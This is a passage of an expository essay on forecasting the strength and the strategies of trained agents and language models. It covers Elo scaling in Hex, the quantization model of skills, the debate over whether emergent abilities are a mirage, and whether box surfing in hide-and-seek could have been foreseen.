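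Building a detector for a strategy that nobody has thought of is hard. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes for two planning concepts, which became readable early in a run of 250 million steps. The researchers had to retrain the probes at every checkpoint because the correct labels depended on the agent's behavior at the time. Such a probe can't be trained on a strategy that the agent has never used.

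McGrath and colleagues tried to avoid choosing concepts in advance by breaking the chess network's activations into 720 recurring patterns and looking at what each one responded to. Some clearly tracked possible moves or threatened squares. Most patterns in the later layers, closest to the choice of move, remain unexplained.

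## Why strength can be predictable when strategies are not

Jones could forecast the ratings of Hex agents without knowing anything about how they played, but Baker and colleagues didn't foresee box surfing even though they followed their hide-and-seek agents closely. Strength might be predictable because it reflects the outcome of many random draws, or because it is the sum of many small skills. Strategies might be harder to predict because each one depends on the one before. They may also only seem to appear suddenly because researchers measure them too crudely.

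### Drawing the highest number

Jones points out that the Hex results resemble a simple game he learned about from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. Jones suggests that each Hex agent might similarly have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that the agent that picks the better strategy wins.

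The pool model leads directly to a strength forecast. Suppose that A draws n numbers and B draws m, all from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, and n of them belong to A, so

probability that A wins = n / (n + m)

This is the Elo formula gA / (gA + gB), with each player's strength g equal to its number of draws n. A player's rating is therefore 400 × log10(n) plus a constant, so ten times the compute adds 400 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of their games.

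This forecast cannot predict strategies. If one agent draws 100 numbers and the other draws 10, the first wins 91% of the time, but each of its 100 numbers is equally likely to be the winning one. The formula also doesn't depend on which distribution the numbers come from, so the gap between the agents' ratings would be the same whether they were choosing among brilliant strategies or mediocre ones.

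In the pool model, strength can be forecast perfectly even when strategies cannot be forecast at all, but this does not show that Hex works the same way. The measured slope in Hex is 510 points, not the 400 the model predicts, and Jones says that without evidence from other games, the resemblance can only count as serendipity. In Connect Four and Pentago, the slope is about 220. The model would fit these slopes if ten times the compute made the pool 19 times as large in Hex and 3.5 times as large in the other two games. But if the pool's growth rate can be chosen separately for each game, the model can fit any straight line, so a straight line is no longer evidence for it.

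The model also assumes that players draw new numbers for every game, whereas a trained agent keeps what it has learned. If two agents kept their numbers, one of them would win every game against the other, and an agent's rating would rise in steps, each time it drew a new highest number. Jones found no such steps. The model also ranks all strategies on a single scale, so it cannot represent cycles like the one in which a specialised opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the specialised opponent.

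### Many all-or-nothing skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose another way for sudden discoveries to produce a smooth curve. They assume that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, and that it either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first. If the k-th skill is useful in a share of cases proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after n skills

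remaining error ∝ 1/n^α

where the remaining error is the part that further skills could still remove.

When α = 1, the shares are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to π²/6, so the first skill covers 6/π², or about 61% of cases. If each case needs exactly one skill, the network fails in the following share of cases.

| Skills learned | Cases the network still fails | Share of those failures that the next skill removes |
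|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.10% |

Each tenfold increase in skills cuts failures to about a tenth. A developer who knew only the first two rows could predict the third quite accurately, even though the network would have learned 900 new skills between the second row and the third. The network still learns each skill suddenly, but by the hundredth, one more skill barely changes total failures.

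A pilot run would also miss most of the skills. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of updates needed to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to how often the skill is useful. With α = 1, the hundredth skill takes 100 times as many updates as the tenth, so a pilot with a hundredth of the updates would learn a tenth of the skills. Its error curve could still give a good forecast of the full run's error.

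Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an artificial task containing 500 subtasks. Each subtask required the network to compute whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. The error on each subtask stayed level and then dropped at its own time, while the average error across all subtasks fell smoothly.

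The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that the prediction error dropped sharply at one size for some words, but fell at several sizes for most. This could mean that predicting a word usually takes several skills, or that the skills are not all-or-nothing. Michaud and colleagues call the all-or-nothing assumption probably their riskiest. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

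In board games, one can check the model by treating each position as a skill. If the model were right, an agent would predict the result well for all positions up to a certain rarity and badly for all rarer ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that in Connect Four the error instead rose smoothly with rarity. This is probably because learning to judge one position helps with similar ones.

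The order of learning did fit the model. The Connect Four agents judged common positions best, even though these are mostly openings, which take a conventional solver far longer to evaluate than the rarer, later positions. The researchers also varied how randomly the trained agents chose moves. This changed both how often each position occurred and how fast strength grew with network size, as the model predicts, although the relationship was not the straight line the model implies.

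This does not yet explain Elo, because the quantization model relates skills to prediction error. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* acknowledges that nobody has a full theory connecting the frequency of positions to playing strength. In Oware, large networks forgot common openings while learning rarer endings, which conflicts with the model's assumption that a network keeps the skills it has learned. Many small skills are therefore a plausible but unestablished explanation for the smooth Hex curve.

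If the model is right, it may be possible to forecast skills as well as strength. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a language model's future ability by estimating how often that ability would help it predict the training text. That text is fixed in advance, but self-play agents generate their own training data, and a skill's usefulness can change as the opponents change. Someone estimating the usefulness of box surfing from a pilot run that ended in phase 3, when seekers could still carry ramps to the shelter, would have ranked it among the least useful skills.

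### A few discoveries in a fixed order

Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, though they say that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes such a hierarchy for language models, in which a model can acquire an advanced skill only after learning all of its prerequisites. In hide-and-seek, a prerequisite may also be something that the opponent has to learn, as the ramp defence was for box surfing.

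To see how much this matters for a pilot run, suppose one game has 100 independent skills and another has five new strategies that can appear only in sequence, like phases 2 to 6 of hide-and-seek. In both games, a run has the same chance of making each discovery once it becomes possible.

| Chance of each discovery | Independent skills learned, out of 100 | Chance of reaching the last of five strategies |
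|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90, give or take 3 | 59% |
| 70% | 70, give or take 5 | 17% |
| 50% | 50, give or take 5 | 3% |

In the first game, luck averages out, and the number of skills learned is nearly the same from run to run. If strength depends mainly on that number, it will be predictable even though two runs with the same number may have learned different skills. In the second game, a single failure prevents every later strategy. If each discovery has a 50% chance of happening, half of the pilot runs would never get past the first phase, and a developer would learn nothing from those runs about the other five phases.

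The small-batch hide-and-seek runs, which stopped before the ramp defence, fit this pattern. Lovering and colleagues found that concepts develop in parallel in Hex, so an agent that is slow to learn one can still learn the others.

A learning curve can be smooth even when skills depend on earlier ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino" model in which a network starts learning one skill only after completing others, and the average error can still follow a power law. With hundreds of skills in the sequence, each adds little to the total, just as it would if the skills were independent. Hide-and-seek has only six phases, and each changes what both teams do for most of the game.

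The comparison between Hex and hide-and-seek is suggestive but not a controlled test. Baker and colleagues published rewards and object statistics, not Elo ratings, so it is unclear whether strength in hide-and-seek rose smoothly while the strategies changed abruptly. Researchers could test this by saving agents throughout a run and having seekers from each point play hiders from every other point. If the ratings climbed steadily during the 270 million episodes before box surfing, strength would be predictable in hide-and-seek too, and the contrast with Hex would lie only in the strategies.

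Baker and colleagues also write in the same paper that the game, as it stands, will probably not produce more than six strategies. Nobody seems to have tested this forecast, and Baker and colleagues had earlier expected the fourth strategy to be the last.

### Jumps that depend on the measure

Language-model researchers have argued over a similar question for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. If box surfing is emergent in this sense, nobody could have predicted it from small pilot runs.

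Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. Suppose that a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If errors are independent, then

probability that the whole answer is right = p^5

As p rises from 50% to 90%, the average number of correct digits goes from 2.5 to 4.5, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%. A researcher who counts only fully correct answers would see an ability appear from almost nothing, even though the number of correct digits increased steadily.

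Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. Performance improved suddenly with model size when they counted only exact answers, but smoothly when they counted wrong digits. Small models had seemed to score zero on exact answers partly because the tests had too few problems to detect rare successes. With more problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both of which give either full credit or none.

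They don't claim that emergent abilities can't exist, and later studies have found jumps that remain under finer measures. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, the average error in predicting text. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2. The probability they gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually, showed the same threshold. A third measure, the Brier score, began to improve before the loss fell that far. Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement need not mean that a model is better at the task, but the earlier improvement makes this threshold less convincing.

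Stronger evidence comes from repeated training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had practised. At many sizes, the models split into those that succeeded and those that failed, with few in between. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact answers with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, except for an abrupt change at the smallest size that could learn the task at all.

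This suggests that a developer could estimate the probability that a full run learns a skill by training many pilots at several sizes, recording what share of them learn it at each size, and extrapolating. A single pilot run cannot provide this estimate. Training many pilots would be expensive, and the developer would have to know which skill to look for.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the jumps within individual runs by checking when language models learned to continue a repeated sequence, using ten seeds for each of five model sizes. The probability of the correct next word stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all of those at the two largest sizes did. Checkpoints were up to 1,000 updates apart,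 so the rise may have been gradual on a shorter timescale, but it took up only a small part of the 143,000-update run.

The jump probably happened because the model learned which earlier words to attend to. The two coincided, and when the researchers copied these attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, most of the missing ability appeared. That checkpoint already had nearly everything it needed, but its answers didn't show it.

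The choice of measure therefore explains many reported jumps but probably not all of them. Even a gradual measure may be hard to extrapolate. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the specific wrong answers as well as the right one, so a forecaster has to predict both. Predicting which strategy an agent will choose presents a similar problem. To predict when seekers will start to surf, a forecaster would have to predict how well both surfing and the alternatives will work for them.

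### Whether a finer measure would have shown box surfing coming

The arithmetic of the five-digit answer might also apply to box surfing, which takes five steps. A seeker has to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it and ride it to the shelter. If a seeker completes each step 10% of the time, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. At 50% per step, 3% of attempts succeed, and at 90% per step, 59% do. The number of seekers standing on boxes might have risen long before surfing became common.

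The researchers could have observed even rare events just by recording them. The agents played about 3.9 million games an hour, so something that happened once in 100,000 games would have happened about 39 times an hour.

The comparison with arithmetic fails, however, because the rewards differ. A language model in training gets credit for each correct digit, even if the rest of the answer is wrong, so the digits can improve separately. A seeker gets nothing for bringing a box to a ramp unless it ends up seeing a hider. Climbing onto a box may sometimes earn a reward by letting the seeker see over a wall, but the earlier steps would still earn nothing by themselves. The separate steps may therefore have stayed rare until a few complete attempts succeeded, and in that case a finer measure would have shown little sign of the strategy beforehand.

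The published statistics aren't enough to settle this. As Baker and colleagues note, figures for how far objects moved don't show the direction, and the slight rise in box movement when surfing began doesn't show whether anybody was on top of the box. A new run that recorded each step separately would answer the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for any claim of emergence, replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones and looking for internal signs of progress before the visible jump.

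Such a run would show whether researchers can predict when a known strategy will appear, but not whether they could have identified box surfing in 2019. They would be counting seekers on boxes only because they now know that seekers ride them. After phase 4, the team believed the seekers had no useful tools left, so they would have had no reason to count anything involving boxes and locked ramps.

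Measuring results takes less foresight than measuring methods. The team could have counted how often seekers found hiders in games where the shelter was closed and all the ramps were locked. By watching recordings of those games, they might have spotted surfing while it was still rare, though many of the recordings would probably have shown only badly built shelters. This approach could shorten a pilot run, but it could not reveal a strategy that the pilot's agents had never tried.

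A finer measure can even mislead if it tracks the wrong strategy. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders in the food-protection game to build a large fort. If they had tracked progress towards it by measuring how much food the hiders' walls enclosed, the figure would probably have stayed low throughout the run. The hiders would have seemed to be learning very little while they were learning to wall in the seekers.
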